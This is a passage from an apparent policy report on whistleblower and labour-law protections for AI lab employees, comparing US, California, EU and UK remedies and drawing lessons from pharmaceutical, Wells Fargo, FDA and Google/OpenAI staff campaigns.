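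Across all the retaliation laws that OSHA enforced in those six years, it found for the employee in 203 of about 19,000 cases, or about 1%, roughly the same rate as under Sarbanes-Oxley. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also send complaints to the Labor Department, which OSHA is part of, so the act's stronger remedies might help employees mainly by improving their position in settlement talks.

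### What drug industry whistleblowers went through

*Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), by Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello, is based on interviews with 26 successful whistleblowers who agreed to talk. Their federal qui tam cases against drug makers had settled between 2001 and early 2009. Twenty-two had worked for the companies they reported.

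Eighteen of those 22 said the company pressured them after they complained. At least eight called the effect on their finances devastating, and one reported losing a home, cars and retirement savings while unable to find work. Thirteen of the 26 reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks, insomnia and migraines. Six reported divorce or other serious family conflict.

The whistleblowers' rewards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, but many felt the money was small compared with the time they spent and the damage to their careers. None said they had sued for the reward.

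The study covers only successful cases, so whistleblowers whose suits failed may have gone through the same strain and received nothing. It also relies on what people remembered and chose to tell. But its findings on retaliation agree with those of Beri and Baker, who found retaliation in more than half of their cases across many fields.

The timing of a payout matters as much as its size. A drug company manager who receives $3 million in the fifth year of a case may have had to sell their house in the second. An AI researcher whose wealth is mostly in unsold shares could run short of cash just as quickly. Anyone preparing to report should work out how many months they could live without a salary.

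### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In early January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, which chief executive Sam Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies discriminating against anyone, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. TechSpot reports that the company also said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

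Both explanations fit the public facts. An employer must take a sex discrimination complaint seriously, even when it is against someone who has been arguing with management. A company that wanted to remove a critic could use such a complaint as a pretext. Or the complaint could be genuine, and the company could have punished her more harshly because she had criticized management.

If the last of these were true and her objections were legally protected, the contributing-factor test would favour her. OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired an executive who faced the same complaint but supported the launch. The best evidence would be how it treated other senior staff accused of similar conduct. That information is in confidential personnel files, which a former employee can usually see only by suing.

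Her claim might fail before anyone opened those files, because opposing a lawful product is worker contestation, which whistleblower laws don't protect. If she had warned a manager that the feature would break a child-protection law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code could apply. Someone in her position should therefore put any legal concern in writing, separately from the argument that the product is a bad idea.

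The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn would face a similar problem, because the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Employees who contest a decision should expect the company to look for other grounds to fire them, so they should be especially careful to follow ordinary rules.

### Remedies under SB 53 and the federal AI bill

SB 53 sets a standard of proof that favors employees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate reasons to do the same thing anyway. Employees can also ask a court for an injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A judge could, for example, order a lab to put a researcher back on the payroll while the case continues, which would help someone who can't afford to wait for a trial. An employee who wins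 can also recover legal fees.

Since 2024, California law has also presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected reports of legal violations, unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption doesn't clearly cover warnings about catastrophic danger, which SB 53 protects in a separate section.

SB 53 does not provide for double back pay. It also does not forbid arbitration, in which a private arbitrator hears the dispute instead of a judge and jury. If a researcher has signed a general arbitration agreement, the lab can probably use it to keep the case out of court. The arbitrator must apply the same law, but the hearing is usually private, the employee may get fewer documents, and there is almost no right to appeal.

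The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give an employee who proves retaliation their old job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. It would also bar companies from forcing the employee into arbitration.

A drafting problem in the bill could cause employees to miss a deadline. The bill allows up to six years to sue in federal court, or three years after the employee learns the important facts. But the employee must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill doesn't state a deadline for that complaint, but it adopts the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. Congress should state a longer deadline in the bill. If the bill passes unchanged, employees should file the complaint within 90 days.

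### A hypothetical claim under each law

Suppose a lab fires a safety researcher who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million of unvested equity, due to vest evenly over the next four years. The researcher is out of work for two years and then wins. Half of the equity, $1 million, would have vested in that time.

The lost salary is two years at $300,000, or $600,000. The table assumes that each law applies and leaves out interest and legal fees.

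| Law | Back pay | Is the equity recoverable? | Can the lab force arbitration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $600,000 | Probably the half that would have vested | No |
| Dodd-Frank, after a report to the SEC | $1.2 million | Uncertain | Yes |
| California law, including SB 53 | $600,000 | Possibly, as damages | Probably, if the researcher signed an agreement |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | $1.2 million | Probably the half that would have vested | No |

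None of these laws mentions unvested equity. The lab would point to its equity plan, which normally cancels unvested shares when someone leaves for any reason. The researcher would reply that they left only because the lab broke the law. This argument is strongest under Sarbanes-Oxley, which entitles an employee who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". Dodd-Frank has no such provision, as the Supreme Court noted in the Somers case. The federal AI bill would allow compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy".

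The other $1 million would have vested after the two years. The researcher's best chance of getting it is to return to the job and have the lab restore the original vesting schedule. If the two sides can no longer work together, a court may award some future pay instead, but the lab would argue that nobody can know whether the researcher would have stayed.

If the researcher recovers the first $1 million, the total comes to $1.6 million under Sarbanes-Oxley and $2.2 million under the AI bill. If a court treated the vested half as part of back pay, it would double that half too under the bill, bringing the total to $3.2 million. The value of a private lab's shares is also uncertain because they have no daily market price. A stake worth $1 million at the dismissal could be worth three times as much, or very little, by the trial.

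Earnings from another job reduce the award. If the researcher had earned $100,000 a year elsewhere, the lost pay would fall to $400,000. The bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which suggests that a court would subtract the earnings before doubling and award $800,000.

If a researcher sues for breach of contract to recover the equity, the contract may require arbitration. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* digest describes a case in which a court refused to send contract claims to arbitration because they arose from the same facts as the retaliation claim. This is only one decision, but it is a reason to bring the two claims together.

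### Employees who depend on a visa

A foreign researcher who loses a job can also lose the right to stay in the United States. Researchers on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled employees, generally have up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave. That is no longer than OSHA's official target for investigating a complaint, and much shorter than the 180 days an employee must wait before going to court.

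The researcher can continue the case from abroad, but an order to reinstate them is of little use without permission to work. Some people waiting for a green card (permanent residence) can apply for temporary permission to work in compelling circumstances, and officials have accepted that employer retaliation may qualify. Approval is discretionary and can take longer than 60 days. None of the AI whistleblower laws or bills extends a visa while a claim is pending, so employees on visas should see an immigration lawyer before they report.

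### Blacklisting in a small field

A lab can damage a former employee's career without breaking any written agreement. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and their senior researchers often know one another. A hiring manager might hear informally that a candidate went to a regulator, and hire someone else. The candidate would receive an ordinary rejection and might never learn about the conversation.

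According to OSHA's guide, Sarbanes-Oxley protects former employees and job applicants. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would expressly forbid blacklisting and retaliation after someone leaves. But the employee would still need evidence of what one manager told another. In California, someone can recover three times their losses if a former employer uses a misrepresentation to keep them out of a job. That doesn't help if the manager said only that the candidate had reported the company, because that statement is true.

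Retaliation can also reach an employee's family. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in the San Francisco Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect relatives. A lab could therefore pass an employee over for promotion because their spouse reported it, without violating SB 53's ban on retaliation. The EU's whistleblower directive protects relatives who have a work connection to the employer. An employee negotiating a settlement can ask for an agreed reference and a promise not to retaliate against a spouse who still works at the company.

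## Acting together, going public and resigning

A company can more easily punish one employee who complains than fifty who complain together. American labour law also protects some joint action even when the employer has broken no rule. Employees who go to the press or resign have much less legal protection, though either step can put pressure on a company that has ignored its staff.

### What labour law protects, and whom it leaves out

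The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, which is joint action by employees over their working conditions, with or without a union. The Act covers two colleagues who ask for higher pay together, and an employee who speaks for colleagues or tries to persuade them to act. It usually doesn't cover someone who complains only on their own behalf. An employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The Board can order the company to restore the job and the lost pay, but can't fine it.

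The National Labor Relations Act doesn't protect independent contractors, supervisors or managers. Supervisors are people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or assign work to others, and managers are people who shape the company's policies. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what to teach and whom to admit, so the university didn't have to bargain with their union. An AI lab could make the same argument about senior researchers who choose its research direction or write its safety policy. The Act probably still protects an engineer who runs evaluations that other people designed.

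Legal protection also depends on what employees complain about. In 2004 the board ruled against two employees of a New York nursing home who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. It found they had complained for the residents' sake, not about their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets during a contract dispute. The leaflets attacked the station's programmes and didn't mention the dispute.

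An open letter warning that a model is unsafe could fail for either reason. A letter would have a better chance if evaluators wrote that a one-week test schedule forces them to work through the night and sign results they haven't checked, because that concerns their own work. The "Right to Warn" letter's complaint about vested equity also concerned terms of employment, although much of the rest concerned public safety.

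State law may provide some of the missing protection. California forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which could help someone who signs a petition to the government. Gantt, writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, adds that an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might be able to sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

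Wells Fargo gave its branch staff quotas for selling accounts, cards and loans. One of its main initiatives in 2006, "Going for Gr-Eight", aimed to double the number of products per customer to eight. Some managers in Los Angeles and Arizona called subordinates several times a day to check on sales. To keep up, employees opened accounts customers had not asked for, and sometimes moved customers' money into them.

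In August 2004, Wells Fargo's internal investigators concluded that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared for their jobs if they missed them, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals, and described two other banks that had dismissed far fewer people after changing their incentives. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer received the investigators' report, but the directors found no evidence that it went any higher.

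Employees also used the ethics line. In January 2010 examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main federal regulator, asked the bank about 700 whistleblower complaints of cheating on the incentive plans. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, answered that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints. Stubben and Welch's research on hotlines suggests this can be true. But the examiners could have tested her answer by reading the complaints, and the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) found no evidence that they looked for the root cause. The OCC itself received 14 whistleblower cases about the bank's sales practices between 2012 and 2016, but its supervision files had no documentation for eight of them.

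Some of the people who complained lost their jobs. Bill Bado, a banker in Pennsylvania, called the ethics line and emailed human resources in September 2013 about pressure to open fake accounts. The bank fired him for lateness eight days after the email. Claudia Ponce de Leon, a branch manager in California, lost her job in 2011 after reporting that her staff were opening accounts without customers' consent. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to rehire her and pay her $577,500. Another employee, Khalid Taha, reported a colleague for deceiving him about products she had sold him. He told reporters that the bank promoted her a few months later, according to Fortune (2016).

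The directors' lawyers found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was limited and unfinished. They asked 11 former employees for interviews, and only three agreed. The bank's employment lawyers had also checked the files of 885 people and found concerns in eight. Some of the 885 had given their names to the ethics line and faced discipline within a year, and others had told the media that the bank had retaliated. A review of files can easily miss retaliation, because a manager who wants to remove a whistleblower will record another reason, such as lateness.

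On 2 October 2013 an editor at the *Los Angeles Times* asked reporter Scott Reckard to follow up a tip from a branch employee whom the bank had just fired. According to American Banker, the former employee said cheating was an open secret and the way to succeed at the bank. The newspaper published articles that October and December. In May 2015 the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank.

On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $50 million to Los Angeles. According to the CFPB, the bank's own analysis found more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank had fired about 5,300 people over the practices. Fortune's *Wells Fargo Employees Who Lost Their Jobs Are Suing the Bank* (2016) reported that two former employees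 sued later that month for at least $2.6 billion on behalf of a different group, employees who had tried to meet the quotas honestly and then lost their jobs or were demoted.

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and controls. The bank was also to replace four directors that year, according to a later letter from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on growth on 3 June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

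### Who ended the quotas

Employees supplied most of the information in this story, but their internal reports achieved little for nine years. In 2012 a project led by human resources recommended that the bank stop raising its sales goals. The bank lowered the goals slightly for 2013, and that year customers began putting money into a larger share of their new accounts, which suggests that more of them wanted the accounts. So the internal critics had some effect before the newspaper published anything.

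The newspaper had a larger effect. In November 2013 Patricia Callahan, the bank's chief administrative officer, wrote that executives were trying to limit further dismissals while "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national". In 2014 management described sales practices to the board as a notable risk for the first time. The articles also prompted the city attorney's lawsuit, according to an Associated Press report that CU Times (2016) cited.

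The fines finally led Wells Fargo to abolish the quotas, a decision it announced on 13 September 2016, five days after the settlement. Regulators deserve less credit for their timing, because staff of the House Financial Services Committee (2020) found that regulators had known about serious problems across the bank for years without alerting the public.

The effect of organised workers is harder to measure. The Committee for Better Banks, a union-backed coalition formed in 2013, started a petition against the quotas after the first *Los Angeles Times* report. It collected more than 11,000 signatures, and bank workers took it to branches and shareholder meetings. The American Prospect, in an article sympathetic to the campaign, says that the committee helped several workers file complaints with local and federal agencies, and that the revelations came largely from its efforts. That is probably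 too generous. The newspaper's investigation began with one dismissed employee, the bank kept its quotas for more than two years after the petition started, and American Banker's *Push to Boost Pay in Branches Gets Help from Wells Scandal* describes the enforcement action as giving the campaign new life. The committee may have been most useful in helping frightened employees reach officials who could demand the bank's records.

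Wells Fargo employees later turned to unions. Workers at a branch in Albuquerque voted for one in December 2023, and workers at 28 locations had done so in just over a year. Wiessner reports in *Wells Fargo workers nix another union as tide turns* that by May 2026 five of those locations had reversed their decision and none had a contract. The union, the Communications Workers of America, accuses the bank of firing supporters and slowing negotiations by insisting on bargaining branch by branch. The bank generally denies wrongdoing and blames the slow pace on union officials and the difficulty of writing some of the industry's first contracts.

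Wells Fargo has more than 4,000 branches, as Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo Union Drive Suffers Setback as Branches Decertify* notes, so fewer than 1% had voted for a union. A branch with nine employees has little power over a policy that headquarters sets. AI researchers work in a few large offices and are harder to replace, which would give a union more power. The bank's Conduct Management Intake Department may be a closer model. Its staff work outside the branches and receive reports of misconduct, and CWA's *Wells Fargo Workers Hold Rally in Charlotte to Demand Fair Contract* reports that the union won a vote there too.

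### The FDA reviewers who wrote to Congress

Nine FDA scientists who reviewed medical devices also acted together. In October 2008 they wrote to a House committee that managers had ordered them to change their scientific findings and had approved devices over their objections. In January 2009 they wrote to John Podesta, who was running President-elect Barack Obama's transition team. Evaluators at an AI lab would be in a similar position if their managers overruled the test results.

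As civil servants, they had a legal right to petition Congress, as well as the broader whistleblower protection for warnings of danger. The letters brought them attention in Congress and the press. Later in 2009 the FDA admitted that outside political pressure had influenced its decision to clear Menaflex, a knee implant that its reviewers had opposed. It afterwards withdrew the clearance.

But in 2010 the agency began to monitor five scientists' computers, after the *New York Times* reported on an internal dispute over the radiation risks of a type of scan and a manufacturer complained that someone had leaked its confidential information. The software took regular screenshots and captured private emails to the scientists' lawyers, to congressional staff and to the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints. The public learned the extent of the monitoring in 2012, partly because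 a contractor had accidentally put thousands of pages of the captured material online. Six current and former employees sued, alleging that the agency had used the information to harass or dismiss them.

The FDA said it was looking for leaks of trade secrets, which it has a legal duty to protect. In 2014 the health department's inspector general accepted that the agency had reasonable concerns about leaks, but criticised it for not properly considering whistleblower protections before it started monitoring. An AI lab has similar reasons to look for leaks. American labour law forbids private employers to spy on protected joint activity, but a lab can often present the same monitoring as ordinary security. Employees drafting a letter together should therefore keep it off company devices and accounts, and keep confidential information out of it.

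### Staff campaigns at Google and OpenAI

The best-known protest over AI concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

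Later campaigns had very different results.

| Campaign | Main demand | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Drop a military contract | About 4,000 signatures | Google let the contract end |
| Google walkout, November 2018 | Change how the company handles sexual harassment | About 20,000 people | Google stopped forcing employees into arbitration |
| OpenAI letter, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman as chief executive | More than 700 of about 770 employees | He returned within days |
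| Google sit-ins, April 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens of people | Google fired about 50 employees |
| Letter on military AI, February 2026 | Keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | More than 200 signatures at first | Google signed a classified AI deal by May |

The walkout had the clearest protection under labour law because it concerned harassment and arbitration, which are working conditions. The Maven letter had a weaker legal claim but succeeded anyway. Google had little money at stake and needed engineers who could easily find other jobs. The head of its cloud business told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million.

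By 2026 refusing military work had become riskier for AI companies. Google had removed its pledge against weapons in February 2025, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The February 2026 letter urged both companies to refuse the same uses as Anthropic (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). This was sensible, because a government can play companies off against each other if only one refuses. The letter gathered a few hundred signatures but did not stop Google from signing an agreement with the Pentagon.

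The 2023 letter worked because nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Researchers who wanted to delay a model would find it much harder to get 90% of their colleagues to sign, since many would lose money if the delay reduced the value of their shares. They also couldn't count on a large company to hire them all.

Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of its London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its weapons pledge. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the legal procedure can make an employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers it serves. American employers also have no general duty to bargain over what they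 sell. A union could still help by paying for lawyers, representing members in disciplinary hearings and negotiating rules on how the company treats employees who refuse to work on a project.

### *Pacing the Frontier* and its opponents

The largest staff campaign of 2026, the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask the AI companies to change anything. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July, and Willison quotes a count of 1,324 by early August. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI, and credit Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, with coining the term "pacing".

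Most of the signatories were not opposing a decision by their employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the petition, and both companies endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For employees of these two companies, signing was closer to joining their employer's lobbying than to protesting.

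At Meta, by contrast, employees who signed were publicly disagreeing with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. By the end of the first day, 62 people there had signed, including the chief scientist of its AI division. That same day, Zuckerberg attacked rival labs' talk of "doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

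Support from executives made signing safer, but 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, still withheld their names. Most employees did not sign at all. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count, based on LinkedIn profiles, in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these figures don't show that the rest disagreed.

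The petition's opponents attacked it from several directions:

- The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down.
- Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the companies, "They could just stop."
- Other critics suspected the large labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out.
- David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rather rely on product liability than on a system of government approval.
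- On the left, Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objected that this petition and a rival industry letter in favour of open models pointed towards the same future.
- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development to stop, welcomed the petition but called it "softpedaling" of a danger to everyone's lives.

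Sinofsky's objection is partly right. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months, so a company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for a treaty. But a competitor could overtake it during a long pause. The signatories wanted governments to solve this problem, and they asked for tools to verify a slowdown rather than for an immediate slowdown. This also answers the objection about China, if the tools would let each country check what the other was doing. The suspicion about competitors is harder to settle, because the petition proposes no specific rule. The critics will have been right if the companies later lobby for licences that only they can afford.

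A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's article argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and that this petition was unlikely to change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that such public signals give officials cover to act. Both could be right, because the petition made it easier for a politician to propose a slowdown but gave no employee more influence over the next training run. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to contestation when he urged labs, in his signing comment, to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

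### When the law protects talking to the press

American law rarely protects an employee of a private company who takes confidential information to a journalist. In 2007 two internal auditors at Boeing, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, spoke to the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* about weaknesses they saw in the company's financial controls. Boeing fired them. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington State held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them, because it covers only reports to federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, and supervisors or others at the company with authority to investigate. The auditors argued that a newspaper article could bring the information to Congress, but the court rejected that argument.

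SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law don't list journalists among the recipients of protected reports either. An AI researcher who reports a false safety claim to the SEC and then gives the same documents to a newspaper would be protected only for the report to the SEC. Going to the newspaper could give the lab a lawful reason to fire them, even if its real objection was to the SEC report. Labour law does protect employees who talk to the press together about their own pay or working conditions.

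The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who go public, but normally only if they first reported to the authorities, either directly or after trying the company, and received no appropriate response within the deadline, usually three months. They can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent or obvious, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They can also do so if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success, perhaps because an official is colluding with the company.

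British law, which covers Google DeepMind's London staff, also allows some disclosures to the press. The employee must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. Usually, the employee must also have already raised the matter with the employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last requirement when the problem is exceptionally serious.

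These European rules would suit AI better than the American ones, because they make an employee try the authorities first but let the employee go public if the authorities do nothing. Three months is a long time to wait when a lab may release a model within weeks, though the exception for imminent danger could help. An employee who relied on that exception would still be taking a risk, since a court would decide only afterwards whether the danger had been imminent enough.

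Going to the press can work even where the law doesn't protect sources. OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity within days of the first news report. At Wells Fargo, one phone call to a newspaper achieved more than hundreds of calls to the ethics line. But that caller had already lost his job, and a current employee would be wise to see a lawyer before speaking to a reporter.

### Resigning or staying

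In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risks surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded employees to leave too.

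Employees can have good reasons to resign. The lab loses skills it needs and can no longer point to a respected researcher as evidence that it takes safety seriously. Someone who has left can criticise the company without fear of dismissal, although confidentiality agreements still apply. Employees who stay may slowly adjust their views to fit a job that pays them in shares.

Staying has different advantages. Korbak and colleagues argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else does. They urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission, even though the company had just fired the three of them. An employee can notice a deleted test result or a missing safeguard and report it while the evidence is fresh. If the most worried people leave, those who replace them may object less. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the members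 who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, taking the strongest criticism with them. He also saw that a believable threat to leave can make criticism more effective.

Employees have more leverage when the lab cannot easily replace them. Google could not easily replace thousands of engineers in 2018, and OpenAI could not replace almost its entire staff in 2023. One researcher on a large team has less leverage, and AI may reduce it further. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios. Mowshowitz expects AI lab employees to lose their leverage over time. If so, a threat to resign is more effective now than it will be in two years, and most effective when many people make it together.

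Influence inside the company matters as much. An employee can ask whether any of their objections in the past year changed a test, a safeguard or a release date. Someone who can name two such changes has a reason to stay, but someone whose warnings were noted and never acted on is giving the lab credibility and getting little in return. Working on safety at a lab doesn't require believing that the danger is small. *AISN #81* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

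Resignations in the drug industry suggest that leaving has little effect unless the person also tells someone with the power to act. At Ranbaxy, Rajinder Kumar's resignation changed little, and the authorities began to act only after Dinesh Thakur wrote to the FDA. Coxon's warning reached a large audience, but it came after the Hugging Face break-in and *Pacing the Frontier*, so it is hard to say how much of the political reaction he caused.

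A public resignation also invites attacks on the person's motives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested Coxon's departure was "orchestrated". A dated account of a written warning that the company ignored is harder to dismiss this way, provided the account reveals nothing confidential.

Resigning can weaken a later legal claim. An employee who leaves voluntarily usually can't sue for wrongful dismissal. The exception, called constructive discharge, applies if the company made conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt forced to leave, but courts interpret it strictly. A safety researcher who resigns because the company overruled them would probably not qualify, while one whose manager took away their projects and cut their pay after they reported a violation would have a better case. Anyone who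 plans to report a violation as well as resign has good reason to see a lawyer before giving notice, because they may lose unvested equity, some legal claims and the right to use the company's internal channel when they leave.

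## Checking whether the company changed

Ranbaxy paid $500 million in 2013, but only inspectors could find out whether its factories had stopped inventing data. In January 2012 a court order had required the company to hire an outside expert to review its factories, withdraw applications that relied on false data and set up an office to check new data. Two years after the order, FDA inspectors visited another Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa. Staff there had retested failing materials until they got an acceptable result, and had not reported the failures. The FDA used the court order to keep that factory's ingredients out of American medicines.

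An AI lab that had deleted failed safety tests could relapse in much the same way, by rerunning a test until the model passes. Someone would have to read the logs a year or two later to notice. The employee who made the first report may have left by then, so settlements with drug companies and banks often have an outsider check for relapses.

### How integrity agreements work

A drug company that commits health fraud can lose the right to sell to Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health programmes. Few large companies could survive that. The health department's inspector general usually agrees not to exclude a company if it signs a corporate integrity agreement, usually for five years. Besides keeping a compliance officer and a hotline, the company typically has four duties:

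1. It hires an independent review organisation, usually an accounting, law or consulting firm, which tests its systems and a sample of its transactions, such as payments to doctors.
2. It sends the inspector general a yearly report that includes the reviewer's findings. Senior managers certify that their departments comply.
3. It tells the inspector general about any probable violation of health programme law within 30 days of identifying one.
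4. It pays a fixed sum for each day it neglects a duty, often $2,500. A serious breach can lead to exclusion.

The company chooses and pays its own reviewer, which is a weakness. But the reviewer must certify its independence, and the inspector general can demand a different firm or repeat the review itself.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 650 integrity agreements signed over twelve years by health organisations of all kinds. The inspector general imposed penalties under fewer than one in ten of these agreements and excluded only a few organisations. These low numbers could mean either that most organisations complied or that officials rarely enforced the agreements.

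Some agreements try to change the incentives to break the law. GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 agreement barred the company from paying American sales representatives according to the prescriptions written in their territories, and required it to set up a way to recover bonuses from executives. In 2019, two years after the agreement ended, the company brought back sales targets for some representatives.

### Pfizer's four settlements

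Between 2002 and 2009, Pfizer and its subsidiaries settled four federal cases over how they sold drugs.

| Date | Drug | Allegation | Who did it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Lipitor | Hiding a discount to avoid paying Medicaid rebates | Warner-Lambert, before Pfizer bought it in 2000 | $49 million |
| May 2004 | Neurontin | Promotion for unapproved uses | Warner-Lambert, before Pfizer bought it | $430 million |
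| April 2007 | Genotropin | Promotion for unapproved uses, and offering a kickback | Pharmacia, which Pfizer bought in 2003 | $35 million |
| September 2009 | Bextra and others | Promotion for unapproved uses, and kickbacks | Pharmacia and Pfizer itself | $2.3 billion |

The total, about $2.8 billion, was less than 1% of Pfizer's revenue over those eight years. The 2009 settlement equalled about 17 days of sales.

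Comparing the penalty with the profit from the illegal sales would be more useful. Suppose an illegal campaign earns $1 billion and the company sees a one-in-four chance that the government will catch it and impose a $2.3 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $575 million, so a company that cares only about money would still expect to gain $425 million from the campaign.

Michael Loucks, the acting US attorney in Boston, said Pfizer was breaking the same laws while its lawyers were negotiating the Neurontin settlement. This is the best evidence that the company treated fines as a cost of business. The other settlements are weaker evidence, because Pfizer inherited most of the conduct from companies it bought, and it reported the Genotropin problem itself.

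The threat of exclusion was also weaker than it looked. In 2010 CNN reported that the subsidiary that pleaded guilty in both the Genotropin and Bextra cases had never sold a pill. Excluding it did not affect Pfizer's sales. Prosecutors feared that excluding Pfizer itself would harm patients who needed its drugs and employees who had done nothing wrong. An AI lab whose models run inside the Pentagon could be similarly protected because it would be hard to replace.

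In 2018 Pfizer signed another five-year integrity agreement, over claims that it had used a charity to pay kickbacks. Pfizer was not unusual among large drug companies. In 2020 Denis Arnold and colleagues reported that 22 of 26 had paid a total of $33 billion in penalties for illegal activity between 2003 and 2016.

### Monitors at banks

When a bank settles a criminal case, prosecutors may agree to drop the charges after a few years if the bank reforms under an independent monitor. The bank usually proposes candidates and pays the one the government accepts. The monitor reports to the government as well as the bank.

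HSBC agreed to a monitor in December 2012, when it paid $1.9 billion after letting drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. The monitor found that reform was too slow and that some American managers had resisted criticism from the bank's own auditors. Prosecutors still dropped the charges in December 2017. HSBC and the Justice Department had persuaded an appeals court to keep a detailed report by the monitor secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether prosecutors were right to drop the charges.

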